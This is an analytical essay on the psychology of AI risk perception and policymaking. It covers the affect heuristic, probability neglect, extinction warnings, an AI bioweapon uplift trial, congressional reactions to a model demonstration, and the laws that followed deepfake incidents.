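A proper test would be feasible. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 state legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from 16, so that he could compare their positions on bills he had and hadn't explained. In *How Research Affects Policy*, researchers invited a random subset of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors in the experiment to a session about research findings. The committee could similarly have shown the models to half of the interested members one week and the other half the next, and asked everyone the same questions in between. With 60 volunteers, that comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Jorge's story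 had an effect that large, but few of the messages in other experiments did.

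## Why do people who see great benefit in AI tend to see little risk?

A long line of research on risk perception has found that people who see a technology as more beneficial tend to see it as less risky, and vice versa. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgments on one general feeling about the technology. If that research is right, the members of Congress who left the April 2026 briefing talking about danger may also have come away with a lower opinion of AI's benefits.

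### Risk and benefit in the world

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that real risks and benefits should be positively related. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but people tend to ban an activity that is both useless and dangerous. If equal numbers of activities are useful and dangerous, useful and safe, or useless and safe, and none are useless and dangerous, the correlation between risk and benefit is +0.5.

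In surveys, people usually rate activities and technologies they see as riskier as less beneficial. They see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, examined this pattern with two different measures and found it robust. They also found that it depended on how people felt about an activity overall. Those who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high.

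The contrast between the world and people's judgments is less certain than it sounds. Finucane and her co-authors hypothesized that risk and benefit are positively correlated in the world, but they didn't measure the true risks and benefits of the things people rated. Some dangerous products of doubtful benefit, such as cigarettes, stay in use for centuries. If a list included enough of them, the negative correlation in people's ratings could be accurate.

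### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

"People see risk and benefit as inversely related" can describe three correlations, which may differ in sign. In this invented example, three people rate three uses of AI from 1 to 10.

| | Reading medical scans | Answering complaints | Swapping faces in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | benefit 7, risk 2 | benefit 4, risk 4 | benefit 1, risk 6 |
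| Ben | benefit 8, risk 3 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 7 |
| Chloe | benefit 9, risk 4 | benefit 6, risk 6 | benefit 3, risk 8 |
| Average | benefit 8, risk 3 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 7 |

The correlation across technologies comes from the bottom row, where uses with more benefit have less risk (r = −1). The correlation within one person's ratings comes from a single row, such as Asha's, and is also −1. The correlation across people comes from a single column. For medical scans, Chloe sees the most benefit and the most risk, while Asha sees the least of both, so r = +1.

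Everyone in the table thinks the more beneficial uses of AI are safer, but the person who sees the most benefit overall also sees the most risk. Only the correlation across people, rather than across uses, can show whether those who see great benefit in AI see little risk.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, collected ratings of 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy, from 575 young Swedish adults. Across activities, risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both, and at −0.86 when one group rated only risk and another only benefit. They take this stability as support for the affect heuristic, but the same figures would appear if everyone knew that ecstasy is dangerous and vaccination is useful. The average correlation within one person's ratings was weaker, at −0.50.

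### Hurried judgments

If people judge both risk and benefit by feeling, they should rely on feeling more when they have less time to think. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. The students rated every item on one scale, risk or benefit, before starting on the other. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown.

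| Correlation between risk and benefit | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Across technologies | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within one person's ratings (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

(The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme.)

Time pressure made the most difference to the correlation across people between perceived benefit and perceived risk. For alcohol, the correlation went from +0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it. Among students who could take their time, those who saw more benefit in an item saw only slightly less risk in it, and only two of the 23 correlations were significantly negative. This counts against the idea that enthusiasts are generally blind to risk. Finucane and colleagues note that participants in the 1994 research rated items quickly as part of a longer session, which might explain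 why some of the correlations were stronger in that research.

The experiment is only suggestive. The difference within people's own ratings reached p = .05 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The time pressure was mild, since hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each item and the others about 5.5. Hurrying may also encourage mental shortcuts that don't involve feeling.

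### Information that shifts the other judgment

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment is more persuasive. They gave 219 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. (The paper gives 213 in one place, but its four groups add up to 219.) Each student read only one of four claims: that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. The students rated both risk and benefit before and after reading.

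The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. The average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. The average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text did not discuss the advantages of nuclear power.

Individual responses were less consistent. Across all 657 pairs of ratings, the attribute that the text had not discussed moved in the predicted direction in 34 per cent of pairs, moved the other way in 22 per cent and stayed the same in the rest. Finucane and colleagues emphasised the pairs in which the text had changed the rating it was meant to change, where the figures were 45 and 23 per cent. But selecting pairs by how people responded weakens the protection of random assignment, so the overall figures are safer to rely on.

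Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 American and British participants.

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
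| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit text, which convinced people that the benefits were low but did not make them see more risk. Efendić and colleagues suggest that the text may have evoked too little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

Nobody read a neutral text, so part of each change may have come from rating the same thing twice. Comparing the groups avoids that problem. The change in perceived benefit differed by 1.75 points between the two groups that read about risk, while the change in perceived risk differed by only 0.48 points between the two groups that read about benefit. Information about risk therefore affected judgments of benefit much more than information about benefit affected judgments of risk.

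### Is feeling responsible?

A survey can't show that feeling drives both judgments, because other things could produce the same correlation. People may already know which technologies are useful and safe. Someone who trusts AI companies will expect them to deliver benefits and control risks. Values can have the same effect. A person who believes only humans should sentence criminals may see no benefit in faster automated sentencing and a serious threat in its spread, without being confused about either.

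Random assignment addresses these explanations, since readers of different texts should on average have started with the same knowledge, trust and values. It doesn't address another possibility that Finucane and colleagues considered, that people asked how risky something is may report its net risk, after subtracting its benefits. They would then give a lower risk rating after learning of a new benefit, regardless of how they felt about it. Finucane and colleagues thought that texts about only one attribute made this unlikely, but readers who already subtracted benefits could easily have kept doing so. The replication offers some evidence against this explanation, because readers who subtracted benefits should have rated the risk higher when told the benefits were low, and they didn't.

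To test whether feeling causes the effect, researchers would need to change people's feelings without telling them anything about risks or benefits. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that neither their experiment nor the original one showed that feeling was responsible. Studies of mood do not settle the question either. Västfjäll and colleagues reported in 2014 that a bad mood strengthened the inverse link. In the American half of the replication, the link was stronger among people who felt good, although few participants felt bad and nobody manipulated their moods. There is good evidence that information about risk changes judgments of benefit, and vice versa, but feeling is still only a plausible explanation.

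### Experts and the public on AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how academic experts and members of the public rated 71 AI scenarios. Perceived risk and benefit were inversely correlated in both groups. The study tentatively attributes this to a desire for consistency, since a technology that seems entirely good or entirely bad is easier to judge than one that seems mixed.

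Among both experts and the public, perceived benefit predicted the overall value people placed on AI better than perceived risk did. Benefit had about the same influence in both groups, but risk had significantly less influence among experts. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree about how risky a use of AI is and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

The study suggests that familiarity makes experts less sensitive to risk, while the public may know less about AI or see more negative portrayals of it. Alternatively, people who put a lot of weight on AI's risks may be less likely to choose a career in the field. If so, teaching the public more about AI would not necessarily make them judge it as experts do.

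If all three ratings partly express how much people like AI, benefit may appear more influential only because the benefit question measures that liking better. The result therefore doesn't show that an adviser could change a minister's view of AI more by discussing benefits than risks. In the replication with nuclear power, gas and preservatives, where people read randomly assigned texts, information about risk changed ratings of benefit more than information about benefit changed ratings of risk.

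### The Mythos demonstration

According to Garbarino, the committee's chairman, Anthropic told Mythos during the May 2026 demonstration to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, and it did. The model could also find and fix the vulnerability.

The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) quotes Garbarino telling Punchbowl News that what he saw was "scary". But he still saw a use for AI, saying in remarks published by the House Committee on Homeland Security that the government needed access to such models to protect its systems. He also wanted guardrails and government involvement in testing, but added, "I don't think we should slow down."

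Garbarino seems to have seen both great risk and great benefit, whereas a simple version of the affect heuristic predicts that a frightened viewer will see less benefit. As with the April briefing, though, his remarks can't show how much he changed his mind, and he may already have wanted agencies to have access to Mythos.

The demonstration also differed from the experiments in that Finucane's students read about either risk or benefit and had to infer the other, whereas Garbarino saw both the theft and the repair. Even if the session had raised every member's ratings of risk and benefit by two points, the correlation between them across members would not have changed. So his reaction doesn't refute the inverse link, but it does show that one person can be both alarmed and enthusiastic about AI.

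### When both should rise

A demonstration of an AI model's power can make it reasonable to raise estimates of both its benefit and its risk. Suppose an official expects a model to find 100 serious software flaws a year, of which defenders will fix 80 and attackers will exploit 20. After a demonstration, the official expects it to find 1,000. If the proportions stay the same, defenders will fix 800 and attackers will exploit 200.

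Now suppose the official learns that banks and utilities will get the model before attackers do, which raises the defenders' share to 90 per cent. Defenders will then fix 900 flaws, leaving 100 for attackers. The official should see more benefit and less risk, and again feelings aren't needed to explain the change. An inverse shift is therefore a sign of the affect heuristic only when the new information is irrelevant to one of the two judgments.

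Ogles made both arguments at his cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on 4 June. In the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he called the ability to find flaws "a powerful defensive advantage" in the right hands. He also said that the most advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix flaws before adversaries found them.

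Garbarino's opposition to slowing down also depends on the assumption that attackers will get comparable models anyway. He argued that people can't keep defending "at human speed" against attacks at computer speed. A slowdown that delayed only the defenders would leave more flaws for attackers to exploit, but one that also delayed the attackers would reduce both the benefit and the risk. The demonstration of what Mythos could do couldn't settle which would happen, because it didn't show what models attackers have or how soon they will get comparable ones.

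Doubts about a model's power should also move both estimates together, but downwards. A viewer who suspects exaggeration should expect fewer thefts and fewer repairs. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports one expert's opinion that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI are "pure hype". Viewers may suspect exaggeration because a company has an obvious interest in convincing officials that its model is useful to them and dangerous in other hands.

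The committee could have tested whether members were responding to feeling or making inferences about the model's power by showing half of them only the theft and the other half only the repair. The affect heuristic predicts that members who saw only the theft would judge the model less useful for defence, whereas members reasoning about its power would judge it more useful. Garbarino, the chairman, continued to take the danger seriously after the demonstration. In September, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (House, 2026) covered a report in which he warned of potential AI-driven attacks.

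### Stories about benefit

Suppose a minister meets a patient whose tumour an AI system spotted after two radiologists missed it. The minister may leave thinking AI is safer as well as more useful. That could be reasonable for scan-reading systems, since missed tumours are a medical risk. But the story is not evidence about voice-cloning fraud, and a general warm feeling about AI could still affect the minister's decision on bank transfers.

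The effect is probably modest. Perceived risk differed by about half a point out of ten between the texts about high and low benefits, which were plain paragraphs that didn't describe a patient. Researchers would need to compare these texts with a vivid story about a patient to learn whether the patient adds anything, and earlier research on vividness gives little reason to expect much.

Warnings may cause a larger error in the opposite direction. A minister who has just read about Mrs Hale might undervalue voice cloning for people who have lost their speech to disease, though her case has no bearing on how much the technology helps them. If people respond as they did to the low-benefit texts, playing down AI's usefulness probably wouldn't make the minister more worried about it.

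Efendić and colleagues also suspect that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, some of the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit would come from the wording of the questions. An adviser could avoid those words by asking the minister to estimate separately how many people the fraud will hurt next year and how many patients will speak again.

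## Do vivid worst cases make people ignore probability?

An estimate of how many people a fraud will hurt is useful only if it affects how much the minister worries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion weakens that effect. He meant that the likelihood of an outcome affects frightened people much less than it should, not that they are indifferent to it.

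Probability neglect is different from the availability heuristic, which may lead a traveller who can easily picture a bomb on a plane to think bombs are more common than they are. A traveller showing probability neglect may know that the chance is tiny and still refuse to fly. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which is driving someone's behaviour.

### What people would pay to avoid a shock

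Sunstein's main evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Some participants imagined facing a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a chance of a $20 penalty. Each person learned how likely the bad outcome was and said what they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
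| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7, 70 times as much. To avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, they offered only five or six times too much.

But each participant saw only one probability, and a 1 per cent chance of a shock is hard to value with nothing to compare it to. The shock was also imaginary. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave 37 people real shocks to the foot and had them choose repeatedly between a stronger, less likely shock and a weaker, more likely one. Their choices fitted a standard formula for how people distort probabilities, with almost the same parameter value that earlier studies had found for hypothetical losses of money. Under that formula, people treat a one-in-six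 chance as if it were about 23 per cent and a five-in-six chance as about 70 per cent, which is far from ignoring probability. The lowest probability tested was one in six, so the results may not apply to the rare events that worry Sunstein.

A large replication did not reproduce the result of another experiment in the 2001 paper. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, and when there was a 1 per cent chance of getting it, 70 per cent did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 per cent choosing the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely. They did not repeat the shock experiment, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in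 a register of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the paper.

Better evidence comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). In the first study, 40 students said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects at different probabilities, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student had named. Students who weighed both versions the same way should have made the same choices in each. Instead, the students picked the option with the smaller average loss in 61 per cent of the money problems but only 49 per cent of the drug problems. In a later study, Pachur and colleagues recorded which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when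 choosing between drugs.

People may ignore probability because an outcome is hard to put a number on, rather than because it stirs emotion. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) point out in *Valuing Money and Things* that money is already a number, so it is easy to multiply by a probability, while there is no obvious way to multiply insomnia by 15 per cent. If that is the explanation, a dull description of a power cut could make people neglect probability as much as a terrifying one.

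Sunstein's own experiment gives this some support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that it was a cancer risk, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Average offer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome description | $133 | $241 |

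When the risk was ten times as large, people offered 2.7 times as much after the plain description and 1.8 times as much after the gruesome one. The increase was smaller after the gruesome description, as Sunstein predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The larger failure is that neither group came close to offering ten times as much. This may be partly because the highest option on the answer sheet was "$800 or more". But Sunstein also cites research in which people offered about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, with no gruesome description. So people are bad at responding to small probabilities in general, and vividness may make them somewhat worse.

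### Three errors about small risks

Someone who overreacts to a worst case may be ignoring its probability or overestimating it, while someone who underreacts may be treating a small probability as zero. Suppose an official is comparing two AI risks for the coming year. Voice-cloning fraud has a 50 per cent chance of costing the public £400 million, and an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 0.5 per cent chance of costing £20 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of £200 million for the fraud and £100 million for the attack.

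| How the official judges | Fraud | Grid attack | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | £200 million | £100 million | Fraud, by 2 to 1 |
| Ignoring probability | £400 million | £20 billion | Grid, by 50 to 1 |
| Overestimating the grid risk (5%) | £200 million | £1 billion | Grid, by 5 to 1 |
| Treating the grid risk as zero | £200 million | £0 | Fraud, with nothing for the grid |

The official who treats the grid risk as zero ranks the risks correctly, but will reject a £10 million safeguard that halves the risk of an attack, even though it would save £50 million on average. If new intelligence then raises the estimated chance of an attack to 2 per cent, the expected loss becomes £400 million and the grid should come first. An official who still treats the risk as zero will also rank the risks incorrectly.

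These errors need different remedies. An accurate figure should help the official who thinks the chance is 5 per cent, but it won't help one who ignores probability, since that official may already know the figure. Researchers can detect neglect by changing the probability and seeing whether the decision changes. Efendić's data on causes of death hinted at this kind of neglect, since people's feelings predicted how much they wanted the state to spend but poorly predicted their estimates of the number of deaths.

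Treating a tiny risk as zero is often sensible for one person on one occasion. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90 per cent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, though, the chance is about 1.2 per cent. Small risks add up much faster across the millions of people a government is responsible for, and so do rare failures in a widely used AI system.

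Vivid examples can help correct the error of treating a small risk as zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for the *New Republic*, Sunstein argues that people are more likely to protect themselves after being reminded of cases that went wrong, but he warns that such reminders can also lead to pointless precautions. An official who hears a story about a blackout might stop treating the grid risk as zero, but the story gives no basis for deciding whether the risk is 0.5 or 5 per cent.

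### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If probability neglect is strong, this fear is reasonable, because people would judge risks mainly by severity, and human extinction is far more severe than a biased hiring system.

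In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who were in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and job losses. People remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

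This is good evidence against the idea that one worry displaces another for ordinary readers. It also suggests that the public does not rank AI risks by severity alone, as it would under pure probability neglect. But headlines are only mildly vivid, and more vivid material might have a different effect.

The result doesn't settle how legislators divide their time. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a committee that gives eight of its 20 hearing days to extinction has 12 left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,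 who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

Extinction warnings could also increase the total time spent on AI. If they persuaded the committee to hold 30 days of hearings on AI instead of 20, bias might get more time, at the expense of some other subject. Anyone who claims that the warnings distract from problems like bias therefore needs to show what would have happened without them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and finds several gaps of this kind. For example, people sometimes blame talk of extinction for the surge of investment in AI, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both. A better test would count hearings, staff and enforcement budgets before and after the warnings became prominent, and compare the changes with those in places where they didn't.

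A weaker version of the criticism is that such warnings achieve little. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human survival. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 attendees thought before and afterwards.

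People chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent. The median estimate moved up one range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, which was recorded as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look larger than it was, since the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times.

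The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it isn't surprising that they started out worried. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent. The Harvard respondents also had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. Only about half the audience completed both surveys, so the results leave out people who left early or lost interest.

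There was no control group either. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as under one in which people were equally likely to move up or down. But that shows only that more people moved up (29) than down (6), not how much of the shift came from the arguments, politeness towards the speaker, or answering the same question twice. The event might still have changed minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

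Even if the event did cause the rise, it is not an example of probability neglect, because the attendees were estimating a probability. If they were wrong, they overestimated it. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, although only 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or more. People who would demand action at any probability might answer this way, but so might people who had sensibly concluded that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify action.

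### Biological weapons

The risk of AI helping an amateur make a biological weapon is a good test case because the worst outcome is easy to picture and researchers can measure at least part of the probability. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making such weapons need expertise people can't get from Google or textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of those steps. TRT World reported that he also said AI could not yet help build a weapon, and called the danger a "medium-term" risk. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by saying that the people building these systems were warning of human extinction.

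Amodei's testimony included an important judgment about timing, but a senator comparing this risk with others would also have needed to know how many people might try, how often they would fail without AI, and how much AI would improve their chances. As an invented example, suppose ten groups try over a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI doubles each group's chance, that rises to 18 per cent. A senator who ignored probability would react the same way to both figures, and so would have no reason to care whether AI raised the risk.

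*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a laboratory study that tried to measure that difference. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models available in mid-2025 or with only the internet, on tasks that model part of the process of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

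These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The team had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. With so few successes, the trial could not detect even quite large effects. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7, and a rise of 7 would double the success rate. So the trial makes a dramatic effect of those models unlikely, but an official who concludes that they made no difference is treating an uncertain effect as zero. Measures of how far people got showed some effects of AI that did not appear in the completion rate.

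The trial's tasks were also easier in some ways than making a weapon. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so success would not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project alone. This is a reason not to infer an alarming probability of attack from any single laboratory result, even a positive one.

Most importantly, the trial concerns models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, including Mythos 5, which AISI tested for hacking in July 2026. A weak result for the older models neither shows that current ones are safe nor contradicts Amodei, who had described a future danger.

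### When nobody knows the probability

The grid example assumed that the official knew the chance of an attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the available estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory lets anyone calculate the chance that it will. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary events doesn't show that someone can tell a 1 per cent chance of extinction from a 0.01 per cent chance.

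The median estimate was 5 per cent among AI researchers, while the Harvard audience's median was already 50 per cent before the talk, which gives some support to this view. The two groups differed and were asked different questions, but an official who needs an estimate can find almost any figure.

Others think governments can wait for better evidence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that any path to extinction by a rogue AI would pass checkpoints that showed the danger had become more pressing. This would be a good reason to wait if the checkpoints were visible and left enough time to act. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee noted the lack of early-warning indicators. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and possibly a distraction, but it would not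 rule out catastrophe.

Sunstein, who popularised the idea of probability neglect, thinks it can make sense to focus on worst cases. In a footnote to the 2002 essay, he distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. He wrote that under uncertainty people might do well to follow the maximin principle, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He developed the idea in later work, including his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*.

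Many of the students choosing between drugs in Pachur and colleagues' study seem to have compared the worst side effects and disregarded how likely each was. That was a mistake because the probabilities were on the screen. If the students had been told only that the side effects were possible, choosing the drug with the milder one would have been reasonable.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's premise can support the opposite of what sceptics usually conclude from it. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can say it is low enough to ignore. The sceptic's best reply is that people can imagine any number of catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and a rule that requires taking them all seriously gives no guidance. Slowing AI down also has a worst case, in which the world lacks a medicine or defence that AI would have provided in time. To apply maximin, people must first judge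 which worst cases are plausible, and that judgment is itself a rough estimate of probability.

As with weak evidence of scheming, an official can often act without settling the dispute. A £10 million safeguard that would certainly prevent a £20 billion attack on the grid breaks even at a 0.05 per cent chance of attack, so an adviser who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent and one who thinks it is 20 per cent should both support it. If the safeguard cost £2 billion, it would break even at 10 per cent. Only the second adviser should then support it, so the official would have to settle the dispute.

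Extinction is harder to fit into this calculation because nobody agrees on how large a loss to count it as. If the loss is infinite, every precaution is worthwhile at any probability above zero, even precautions that contradict each other. If the loss is very large but finite, the cost of the precaution matters. Officials could then justify a cheap measure, such as requiring developers to report dangerous test results, on almost anyone's estimate of the risk. A ban on training more powerful models would cost far more, so its supporters would need a defensible estimate of the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

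## Which deepfake incidents changed the law?

Officials who can't agree on how likely a harm is may still act after a focusing event that everybody has seen. The encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* includes rarity in its definition of such events, and explains that they can expose a policy failure, mobilise people who want it fixed and make change possible for a time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and interest groups often tried to expand or contain the issue afterwards.

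Whether an incident leads to a law depends partly on how visible the harm is. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, reports that outrage over the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results, though Birkland also points out that nuclear politics was already polarised. The spill can explain why the deadlock ended, but not why Congress was already considering legislation.

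A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Sexual deepfakes are more like the oil spill than the reactor, because the face is recognisable, the wrong is obvious, and a legislator can understand the harm without knowing how the software works. The harm has already happened, so nobody has to estimate its probability. Sexual deepfakes fit the definition badly in one respect, because they aren't rare. Only the widely known cases are rare, and those tend to involve a famous victim or an enormous number of images.

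### What followed the best-known cases

In early 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on the social network X. techyes (2026) reports that the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act later that year, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. The bill would let anyone shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue the people who knowingly made or shared it without consent. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

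The next scandal began in late December 2025, when X began letting users edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users made sexualised images of women and girls from ordinary photographs and shared them on the platform. According to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*, the images spread fastest around New Year's Eve. Lawmakers in Washington, London and Brussels responded.

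| Incident | Already in place or pending | What followed | How soon | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift images, early 2024 | A 2022 US right to sue over real intimate images | Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act; no House vote | Within the year | Nobody yet; the bill would cover anyone in a sexually explicit deepfake |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | The DEFIANCE Act, reintroduced in May 2025 | Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026; no House vote by early December | About two weeks | As above |
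| Grok images | A British law against creating such deepfakes | Government sped up the offence | About two weeks | People depicted without consent |
| Grok images | Amendments to the EU's AI Act, with no ban on sexual deepfakes | Ban published on 24 July 2026 and in application since 2 December | Seven months to publication, eleven to application | Identifiable people in realistic intimate material, and children |
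| Fake images of the politicians Ebba Busch in a bikini and Giorgia Meloni in lingerie, 2026 | The same EU amendments | No ban that covers such images | – | – |

In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a US federal law on sexual deepfakes. It made posting intimate images of someone without consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or fake, according to CBS News in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*. Websites must also remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

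### Did the incidents cause the laws?

A law that follows an incident might have passed anyway. There is no control group of legislatures that never heard about Grok, so the best available check is to ask three questions about each case.

If a bill had already been drafted before a deepfake incident, the incident can explain when the bill moved, but hardly what it contained. A sponsor's citing the incident is only weak evidence that it influenced the law, because politicians promoting a bill will use the best-known example they can find, but if no sponsor mentioned it, that would count against a connection. If figures on victims had appeared earlier without effect, the incident may have supplied something the figures lacked, although the problem could also have grown in the meantime.

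The evidence on whether the Swift images changed the law is inconclusive. The DEFIANCE Act extended a right that Congress had already created in 2022. SVPA, a group that campaigns against sexual violence, says it worked with victims and Congress on the draft, but it isn't clear whether that work began before the images spread. The order of events fits the idea that Swift's case helped the bill through the Senate, but there is little other evidence for it.

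Statistics on deepfakes were circulating before 2024. IBTimes UK's *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'* mentions a 2019 study, cited during the Senate's proceedings, in which 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. Congress did not make sharing such material a federal crime for another six years. But according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, California and Virginia banned sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, long before the Swift images, so legislators don't always need a famous victim before they act.

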